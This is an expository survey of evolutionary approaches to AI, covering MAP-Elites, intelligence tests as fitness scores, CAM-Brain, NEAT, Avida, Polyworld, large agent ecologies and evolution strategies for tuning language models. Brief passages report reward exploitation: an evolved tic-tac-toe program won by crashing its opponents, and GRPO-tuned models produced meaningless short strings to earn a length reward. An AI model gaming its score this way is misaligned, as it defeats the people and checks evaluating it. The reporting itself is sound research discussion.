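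### A map of 13,000 gaits

MAP-Elites, one of the ideas behind AlphaEvolve's database, rewards solutions both for performing well and for differing from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the basic version.

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which designs should differ, such as height and weight.
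2. Divide each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is one cell of a map.
3. Generate some random genomes, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its genome, or cross it with another.
5. Test the new design and find its cell. If the cell is empty or the new design beats the one there, put it in. Otherwise discard it.
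6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

A tall, slow robot never has to compete with a short, fast one, so the population cannot collapse into copies of one winner. A mediocre design in one cell may also have an excellent descendant in another, which helps the search when the score is deceptive.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this method to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each genome was 36 numbers that controlled the robot's 18 motors. The six features were the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Each feature had five possible values, so the map had 15,625 cells. After millions of simulated trials, it held about 13,000 gaits. The search filled the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground, which the team had assumed would stay empty. In the gait it found, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on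 its elbows.

The researchers then damaged the real robot and gave it no information about the damage. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its speed, and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait's measured speed exceeded 90% of the highest remaining prediction. This stage uses Bayesian optimisation rather than evolution, and typically took about a minute and eight trials.

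| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (metres per second) | Gait chosen from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison, since it was not designed for a damaged robot. A better test of the map is to run the second stage without it. Searching the 36 numbers directly in this way found no working gait. Many of the useful gaits would not have been the fastest on an intact robot, so a search for the single fastest one would probably have discarded them.

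The method needs a great many trials, as Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The map also grows quickly as features are added. Twenty features with five ranges each would make about 10^14 cells.

### Scoring intelligence

Higher intelligence means a wider ability to learn and solve new problems, so agents have to be scored on problems that are new to them. If every generation takes the same test, any mutation that stores an answer in the genome will spread. The population then learns the test by rote, even if no individual agent can learn. Ellefsen's team guarded against this by changing which objects were food, but overlooked the order.

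New problems make the score noisy, because some agents get easier ones or guess well. An agent that solves half of all problems will typically score within about five percentage points of 50% on a test of 100. Each agent would have to attempt about 20,000 problems for the expected gap between this agent and one that solves 51% to equal two standard errors. Giving both agents the same new problems reduces the noise. Selection can also work with a less reliable score, but more slowly, because weaker agents then win more often by luck.

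Each problem also requires a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that scoring intelligence would plausibly require simulating an agent's brain development, learning and thinking.

Competition between agents makes the test harder as opponents improve, which seems to remove the need to write problems, but it also rewards any way of winning. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by making a move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

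Lehman and Stanley list other ways in which competition fails. The agents may settle into mediocre play, or cycle through strategies, each beating the last, until the first one works again. One side may get so far ahead that the other always loses. All the losers then have the same score, so selection cannot favor the ones that are improving.

### Legg's graded tests

In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed selecting agents directly for intelligence. Natural selection rewards reproduction, and intelligence helps with that only sometimes, so Legg expected a direct score to produce intelligent agents much faster. The agents would start with trivial problems of recognising patterns and responding to them. The problems would gradually get harder, but the agents would have to keep solving the easy ones so that their abilities stayed general.

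The idea rests on a formula that Legg and Marcus Hutter presented in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

| intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V |

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could generate, so an agent cannot get a high total by being good at only one thing. Simpler environments count for more because each extra bit of K halves the weight.

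The formula cannot serve as a score as it stands, because no program can calculate K for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out more generally that a definition of intelligence does not necessarily provide a way to measure it. At a conference in 2010, Legg described a practical version, an automatic test with more than 1,000 environments. According to Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the talk, he did not specify the set of possible environments. That choice can greatly affect the score, and so can the choice of programming language, because K depends on it. A language that makes one environment's program 20 bits longer cuts that environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

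The weights also mean that selection barely rewards solving hard problems. An environment that needs ten more bits than another has about a thousandth of the other's weight, so an agent that masters a hard problem hardly raises its total. Legg's gradual schedule avoids this by changing the test as the agents improve, but somebody has to decide what comes next. Lehman and Stanley doubt that this is possible for ambitious goals, because the graded tasks have to follow the steps that lead to the goal, and those steps may not be known in advance. A badly chosen series of tasks would be deceptive in the same way as the hard maze.

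A machine can also pass a test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter point out that people once saw feats of memory and arithmetic as signs of intelligence, though machines do both easily. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) raises doubts about whether one test can suit every kind of subject. A model with the abilities of a rat might fail a problem because it has no interest in the reward or cannot tell two symbols apart. According to Adjodah and Hadley's *Measuring the Progress of AI* (2015), Ben Goertzel has objected that not all intelligent systems seek rewards. This is less of a problem for an engineer, who can start with a model that seeks them.

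Some sceptics think abstract puzzles could never produce general intelligence, and the agents would need a world like the one in which animals evolved. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would plausibly be more efficient than a copy of nature. No experiment has settled the question. Legg said that nobody knew how well his measure would work as a fitness score.

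*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, takes a more practical approach and sorts AI systems into levels by performance and generality. Levels are useful for comparing finished systems, but they are too coarse for selection. If a hundred mutants are all at the same level, the search can't use the score to choose among them.

Whatever test the engineers chose, they would need a second one, with different kinds of problems, to find out whether the agents had become more intelligent or only better at the first test. They could not use the second test often, because if they kept the runs that did well on it and dropped the others, they would be selecting for that test too.

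## Evolving a brain from scratch

Evolution on Earth started without brains, so an engineer could also start with random or very small neural networks and let selection build them up. This is a form of neuroevolution, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights or structure of a neural network. An early plan, and one of the most ambitious, was for a robot kitten with a brain of tens of millions of neurons.

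### The robot kitten

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By the end of 1998 the target had fallen to 40 million, and the brain was to control a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko. Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that the developers hoped the robot would develop "the sort of intelligence seen in animals".

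De Garis planned to evolve the brain in small modules and then join them. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes each module as a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, with room for 1,152 neurons. The genome gave every cell a six-bit growth instruction, such as "grow straight" or "turn left". Neurons sent growth signals into the blank cells around them, and the instructions steered those signals until branching fibres connected the neurons. The computer then fed pulses into the module, compared the output with a target, and bred from the modules that came closest.

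Evolving one module could take 60,000 trials. A special-purpose computer from MIT took up to 69 minutes to run them, so evolving 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, therefore built the CAM-Brain Machine out of FPGAs to evolve a module in about a second.

While they waited for the machine, the team evolved some modules in software. One computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, and got 240 of 256 outputs right after about 20 generations. Another stayed silent for 30 ticks of the clock, fired for 20 and went silent again. The team was most pleased with a module that fired more often when a line moved down a grid of inputs than when random dots appeared, much as certain cells in a cat's visual cortex do.

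De Garis moved to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), a mailing-list post, relays his own account that the machine evolved modules in a few seconds, but that he saw it running for only about a month. Starlab did not pay the full price, so the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab then went bankrupt.

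De Garis never showed a brain. In a February 2000 email, he wrote that he had no experience yet of putting many modules together, and that working out how to do it was now his biggest challenge (de Garis 2000). His later account does not describe any joined modules, or a kitten under their control. The money ran out before he combined the modules, so it would be wrong to say that they failed when combined.

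Still, the plan had a problem that money alone would not have solved. Selection worked on each module separately, against a target that a person had written, and nothing rewarded a set of modules for making a kitten behave sensibly. People would have had to design the brain's organisation themselves. De Garis and colleagues estimated that specifying each module would take half an hour of human thought, or two years for four engineers to cover 32,000 modules, and they expected the overall architecture to be harder still. Small errors would also have added up. Most of the errors in the "exclusive or" module came from the time signals took to cross it, and in the finished brain a signal might have had to pass through 20 or more modules in a row.

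### Growing a network without breaking it

De Garis fixed the size of each module in advance. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, the method Lehman and Stanley later used for their maze robots. NEAT starts with minimal networks, in which the sensors connect directly to the outputs, and adds parts by mutation. Some mutations add a connection, and others insert a new neuron into an existing connection, with weights that leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged.

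Networks with different structures are hard to cross. Suppose a job needs three neurons, A, B and C. One parent stores them in the order ABC and the other in the order CBA. If crossover swaps the last neuron, the children are ABA, which lacks C, and CBC, which lacks A.

NEAT solves this by numbering new connections in the order they appear. Every inherited copy of a connection keeps its number. *NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT)* calls these numbers historical markings, because two connections with the same number have the same origin. Suppose two parents share connections 1 and 2. In parent X, a mutation has inserted a neuron into connection 1, creating connections 3 and 4. In parent Y, another mutation has inserted a neuron into connection 2, creating connections 5 and 6.

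| Connection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent X | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Parent Y | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Child, if X has the higher score | from either | from either | from X | from X | no | no |

The child takes each shared connection from one parent or the other at random, and everything else from the better parent, so it never ends up with half of a structure.

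The numbers also help to protect new structures. A new neuron seldom raises a network's score until later mutations have adjusted its weights, and selection would normally remove it before then. NEAT sorts the population into species by counting the connections that two networks do not share and comparing the weights of those they do. Each species then gets offspring in proportion to its average score, whatever its size, which gives a new structure some generations to improve. For example, a species of three networks with a new structure and an average score of 8 gets 80% as many offspring as a species of 60 ordinary networks with an average of 10.

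NEAT beat the best method that kept the network's structure fixed on a standard test, balancing two poles on a moving cart. But a network that gained one neuron per generation would need about a million generations to reach the size of a honeybee's brain. An encoding that copies whole parts, like the one Sims used for his creatures' legs and their controllers, can add many neurons in one generation.

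### Complex functions from simple ones

Adding parts helps only if some of the intermediate stages score better than what came before. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much this matters using Avida, a computer world in which digital organisms copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time.

An organism could gain extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Its instruction set contained only one logic operation, NAND, so every other function required several instructions. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit, and needs at least five NANDs. The simplest functions doubled an organism's running speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

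Each population started as 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but not do any logic, and ran for roughly 16,000 generations. The researchers changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row did not evolve EQU, even though each tested about 21 million genomes, compared with 12 million in the first row. Without a reward for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could form.

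Lenski and colleagues followed one successful population mutation by mutation. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them to do so. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working. The same thing happened in two of the other 22 successful populations.

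This result is fairly encouraging for anyone writing a series of graded tests for intelligence. The intermediate steps must be rewarded, but the list of steps need not be exactly right, since leaving out any one or two of them made little difference. However, Lenski and colleagues knew what the steps were, because logic functions have a natural order, by the number of NANDs they need. Lehman and Stanley's doubts about graded tasks for more ambitious goals therefore still stand. These organisms also have no brains, and a program that performs EQU has inherited the ability rather than learned it.

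### A brain that is good enough

The agents in Larry Yaeger's Polyworld do have brains. They see a small rendered image of the world in front of them, and they can move, turn, eat, mate, attack, change their brightness and narrow their field of view. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) describes a series of runs in which they had roughly 50 to 200 neurons. Connections between neurons also change during an agent's life by Hebbian learning, a rule that adjusts a connection according to how active the neurons at its two ends are. Agents leave offspring if they find enough food and a mate, without being ranked by a fitness score.

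Brains in Polyworld tend to become more complex over time, but this does not show that complexity is useful. If the first brains are as simple as possible, random change can only make them more complex. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) separated the effect of selection from that of random change. They ran the world normally and recorded every birth and death. Then they ran it again from the same start, with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The second run had the same population history and comparable amounts of mutation, but no selection.

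They measured complexity as

| C = H(all neurons) − the sum, over every neuron, of H(that neuron, given all the others) |

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the activity is. If the neurons all fire independently, the two terms are equal and C is zero. If they all do the same thing, C is low because the activity of the whole network varies little. C is high when the neurons behave differently from one another but still affect one another.

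Over ten pairs of runs, each about 400 generations long, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it for about the first 4,000 of the 30,000 time steps. The first agents could not sustain their numbers, so a better brain made a real difference. Once the agents became good enough at finding food and mates, complexity in the runs with selection levelled off at about 0.28. In the runs without selection, it drifted higher and finished at about 0.33. Selection was now holding complexity down, because most changes to a brain that worked made it work worse. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because some agents had found a better way of living.

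Yaeger and colleagues also tried using C itself as the fitness score. C rose to about 0.9, but the agents spun on the spot, so a high score on this measure of complexity does not necessarily mean a clever brain. They suspect the spinning maximised the variety in what the agents saw.

### Sixty thousand agents

Polyworld's populations were small by current standards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used modern hardware to study a much larger world in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. The team, based mainly at Harvard, ran populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Most runs lasted 2 million steps. The largest took about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a processor made for AI data centres, or about 14 hours when the agents could see and attack.

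Each agent has its own neural network, with about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and random weights at the start. The network has no memory and does not learn, so it responds only to what the agent's sensors register at that moment. There is no reward. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. An agent with enough of all three can produce a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with a little random noise added to every weight. Agents die when they run short of something or grow old, and whatever they were carrying stays on the ground.

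In one set of experiments, the world was a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. The agents multiplied in the water at first. Some wandered onto land, could not find their way back and died there, so biomass gradually moved from the water to the land. In one typical run, this continued until the water could no longer support any agents, and the last one died at around step 185,000. By then, a large amount of food lay on land, available to any agent that could fetch it and return to the water.

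Lineages of agents with a built-in compass evolved to do this. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as a success if the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

| World | Agents at the start | Success with compass | Success without | Extinct with compass | Extinct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
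| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

World size matters in itself, and not just because a larger world gives more chances for a lucky mutation. The team compared 4 worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128, so that each group had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, the foraging trips evolved in all of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but the smallest worlds often failed to produce them and often died out.

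There are several likely reasons. A large population can survive a run of bad luck that would wipe out a small one, which gives useful behaviour time to appear. It also has more births, and so more mutations. A mutant that does well in one area takes a long time to spread across a large map, so other lineages have time to evolve different behaviour. The outcome depended on how many agents the world could feed, not on how many it started with, since populations that began with 128 or 8,192 agents soon settled at a similar size.

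The trips may require less intelligence than they seem to. On an island, or on a strip of land between two seas, an agent that keeps walking east will always reach water, and the trips evolved there in every run with a compass. No rule that simple works around a lake, where trips evolved in two of four runs, or along a channel, where they evolved in three of four. An agent can also sense how much water it is carrying, so "go back when thirsty" presumably replaces much of the memory an animal would use.

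Another set of experiments tested vision in an ocean world where agents could attack. Some agents saw the 7 × 7 patch of cells around them, and the others were blind. The figures are averages over four runs.

| World | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
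| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sighted agents spent less time moving and more time eating than blind agents, and the same ocean supported more of them. This advantage grew with the size of the world, from about 1.3 times the blind population to 2.8 times. Sighted agents attacked with about the same accuracy in worlds of every size, while the accuracy of blind agents varied. An attack kills everything in a 3 × 3 square, and blind agents sometimes gathered in clusters so dense that almost any attack would hit one of them. In the largest world, blind agents killed far less often per attack, which made the sighted agents' greater skill clear.

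### Eyes that suit the job

Bejjani and colleagues chose what their agents could sense, but in *What if Eye...?* (2025), Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues let the eyes evolve along with the networks that process their signals. Agents that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. Agents that had to tell objects apart evolved more camera-like eyes with sharper vision. Lenses also evolved, because a wide opening lets in more light but blurs the image, which a lens can focus.

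Each agent learned to use its eyes by reinforcement learning, so evolution did not have to produce that skill. Selection shaped the eyes around a learning method that people had designed, as it shaped the robot bodies in Gupta's experiment.

### What has evolved, and what has not

Starting from random or minimal networks, evolution has produced agents that swim and walk, find food by sight, follow a compass between food and water, and kill their neighbours for what they carry. Some agents are also capable of simple learning, such as telling food from poison by trial and error. Insects have most of these abilities. None of the worlds described here has produced an agent that remembers where it hid its food, plans a route, makes a tool, or solves a kind of problem that its ancestors never met. Bejjani and colleagues mention simulated agents that learned to use tools in a game of hide-and-seek,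 but those agents were trained with reinforcement learning rather than evolved.

Small worlds are one possible explanation, and they account for many extinctions, but two of the four populations in the smallest beach world still evolved foraging trips. The bigger worlds mostly made the same behaviour more dependable, as one would expect if a long beach poses the same problem as a short one. Variety may matter more than area. Polyworld's brains stopped growing more complex once they could cope with their world, and Yaeger and colleagues expected a richer world to make them more complex, though they had not tested this. In an interview with John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, Aaron Walsman, who led the Harvard work, says "We don't know yet" whether building a virtual octopus or bird would take a huge world or only a small, well-designed one.

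Small networks are a weaker explanation, at least for these tasks. Bejjani and colleagues tried networks from about 8,000 to 78,000 parameters. In the 256 × 256 beach world, all the populations with the smallest networks died out, but so did half of those with the largest. In the 512 × 512 world, populations with either size foraged and survived, and neither size did better than the standard network. An octopus surely needs a bigger brain than any of these agents had, but a bigger brain has more parameters to evolve, and it helps only once the environment rewards something that smaller brains can't do.

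The lack of learning during life seems to be the most serious limit. The Harvard agents have fixed weights and no memory, so they can only react, however large their world is, and selection has no ability to learn that it could broaden. Adding a learning rule is not enough, since Polyworld's agents had one and levelled off anyway. Agents also need a world where learning is an advantage, which Ellefsen's agents had only when food and poison came in random order. None of these experiments has combined a large population, a world full of different problems, and brains that can keep learning throughout life.

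## Choosing between evolution and gradient descent

The Harvard agents had networks of about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. Large language models have billions, which their developers set by gradient descent. At that size, the choice of method depends mainly on how much the designer learns from each trial.

In an evolutionary search, each trial returns one number, the fitness score. If a mutant with a billion altered parameters scores slightly better than its parent, nobody can tell which alterations helped. Gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which works backward from the error at the network's output to calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. This takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forward, and it shows which way to adjust all billion parameters at once.

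### What thirty scores can tell

An evolution strategy gets more out of its scores by combining them. It makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy, scores them all, and then moves the original:

| new parameters = old parameters + α × the average, over all N copies, of (weight × noise) |

The noise is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, and α sets the step size. The weight is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A copy that scored below average gets a negative weight, so the network moves away from that copy's noise.

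Take a network with two parameters, only the first of which affects the score.

| Copy | Noise in parameter 1 | Noise in parameter 2 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.5 | 6 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +0.8 | 4 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1.2 | 6 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −0.3 | 4 | −1 |

Multiplying each noise value by its weight and averaging the results gives +1 for the first parameter and −0.3 for the second. After weighting, the useful changes, which are those to the first parameter, all have the same sign, so averaging doesn't shrink them. The changes to the second parameter have an average size of 0.7, but their signs differ after weighting, so they partly cancel.

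With a billion parameters, there is much more noise to average out. Each list of n random numbers has a length of about √n, but only about 1 unit lies along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Averaging N weighted lists keeps the useful part at about 1 and shrinks the rest to about √(n/N). The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they align, is therefore about √(N/n) when N is much smaller than n. For 30 copies and a billion parameters, that is roughly 0.0002. Reaching 0.7 would take about a billion copies for a single step.

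*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same ratio for a model with seven billion parameters. With 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

This need not be fatal, because moving in an irrelevant direction may do no harm. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simple model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder. The difficulty depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent adjustments that the task requires. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that this number is very low for language models after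 their main training.

### A thousand processors at OpenAI

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Their main innovation was to reduce the data that processors had to exchange. Each processor could regenerate the others' noise from shared random seeds, so it only had to send them its score. Processors using gradient methods have to send a number for every parameter. With 1,440 processors, the team trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes.

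On most Atari games, the evolution strategy needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C, a reinforcement learning method of the time. It partly made up for this by skipping backpropagation, which cut the computation by a factor of about three. An hour of evolution on many processors used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

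The design of the network also mattered. In some games, randomly altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so their scores provided little information to guide the search. The team fixed this by making the networks more sensitive to small changes in the image.

### Tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies with a population of only 30 to tune every parameter of seven language models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. For several years before that, few researchers had thought the method could handle a language model.

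The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the seven models solved.

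| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

Evolution gained an average of 36.4 percentage points across all seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The researchers used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned them for each reinforcement learning run.

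They also rewarded a model for giving answers as short as the correct one. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't do this in their tests, even without the penalty. They suggest that it favours regions where many similar networks score well, and that networks that exploit the reward are seldom found in such regions.

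Qiu and colleagues suggest that the Countdown results depend partly on where each method adds randomness. Reinforcement learning picks each word partly at random, so a long answer involves hundreds of random choices but receives only one score. The evolution strategy adds noise to the parameters once, and each copy then answers without further randomness. Averaging over the copies may also smooth out a jagged fitness landscape. They call this explanation a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

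### Thirty worse copies and a better parent

Dailey and colleagues, several of whom had worked with Qiu, tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through the run, all 30 copies began to score worse than their parent in almost every generation, yet the parent kept improving. Rechenberg's one-parent search would have rejected all 30 copies and kept the parent unchanged.

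In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise moves every copy almost exactly the same distance from the parent. The noise therefore lowers all the copies' scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences between scores still show which directions are better. The step that follows does far less damage because, with the settings used, it is only about an eleventh as long as the noise in any one copy.

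With smaller noise, some copies did beat the parent, but the run made much less progress because tiny irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions. Moving a short distance toward the single best copy also worked, though not as well as averaging all 30.

All of this depends on the starting point, because gradient descent had already trained Qiu's seven models on a vast amount of text before evolution began. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) show how much easier this training makes the search. They created up to 5,000 versions of a trained language model by adding random noise, kept the best 50, and had those vote on each answer, all without iterating. With equal computation for training, this matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy in most of their tests, although part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

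Random changes helped more often in larger models. Gan and Isola also tried a thousand random changes on a small untrained network, and these had almost no effect on its behavior. They compare that case to looking for a needle in a haystack, where a method such as gradient descent becomes important. If random guessing can tune a trained model, Qiu's success is weak evidence that evolution could have built the model's abilities.

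### What the models forget

Later comparisons have been less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was usually about four percentage points or less, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution.

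They also checked whether the models kept their older skills. During evolutionary training on Countdown, one model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level. It kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped rising. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, had better results with a four-billion-parameter model. Evolution beat GRPO on all four tasks when they gave it 300 steps per task. Training on the tasks in sequence for that long damaged skills learned on earlier tasks, so they cut it to 100 steps each. Even then, evolution moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, and the distance closely matched the prediction for a random walk. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% after evolution but rose slightly after GRPO.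 On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points after evolution and fell 1.3 after GRPO.

The long random walk follows from the formula, but the forgetting may have another cause. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the forgetting to overfitting on the training examples, and reports that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings. This explanation is plausible because Abdi and Hoy both trained on only 200 examples per task.

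### Starting from random weights

Evolving a large network from scratch requires far more than 30 copies, and the noise then takes a lot of computing resources. A layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights, and a standard evolution strategy needs a separate random number for each weight in each copy.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shortcut called EGGROLL. It draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so 8,192 random numbers fill a 4,096 by 4,096 table. The noise in each copy then has a very simple pattern, but the average over many copies is more complex. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

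The shortcut seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, use a simplified model of the score to calculate that it adds about 0.1% to the variance of the estimate for a layer of this width. Their improved version beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests with equal training time.

Sarkar and colleagues first tuned existing language models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL doesn't have to store the data that backpropagation needs, so one processor could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO.

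They also trained a small language model from random weights, which is a much better test of whether evolution can replace gradient descent. The model had six layers and predicted text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, evolution reached an error of 3.40 bits per character. A network of the same depth and width, trained by a basic form of gradient descent on equally large batches of text, had an error of 3.58. The evolutionary run took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

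Evolution can therefore train at least a tiny language model from scratch, and it can make up for limited data with more computation. But both results are poor, since large language models achieve less than one bit per character. The √(N/n) rule also suggests that the extra computation will grow with the number of parameters, unless the intrinsic dimension of the problem stays small.

### Jobs that suit evolution

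Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters and a way to calculate how each parameter affects that score. Sony's engineers had neither when they timed AIBO moving across a carpet. Matthews and colleagues used a differentiable simulator, which provided both, and designed a moving robot in ten attempts.

Ordinary gradients don't work for spiking networks because their neurons either fire or stay silent, so a small change to a weight usually leaves the network's output unchanged and occasionally changes it a lot. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to this problem. Sarkar's small language model stored its weights as whole numbers from a limited range, which also makes gradient descent awkward. The number of legs on a robot and the lines of a program pose the same difficulty, which is why AlphaEvolve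 searches over code by mutation and selection.

A score can also depend on several separate runs of a model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question and then, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A right answer earned two points if the model said it knew the answer and one if it said it didn't. A wrong answer earned one point if the model said it didn't know and none if it said it did. Backpropagation cannot follow a calculation from one conversation to the other, so they used an evolution strategy. Before training, a three-billion-parameter model was wrong on 54% of the questions it said it could answer, and afterwards on 30%.

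Evolution also has an advantage when the score comes long after the actions that earned it. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple reinforcement learning estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions in a trial, because each action adds its own randomness. The evolution strategy adds noise only once, at the start, so its noise doesn't grow in this way with the length of the trial. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem, for example by giving less weight to distant rewards, but such methods can give misleading estimates when an early action has lasting effects.

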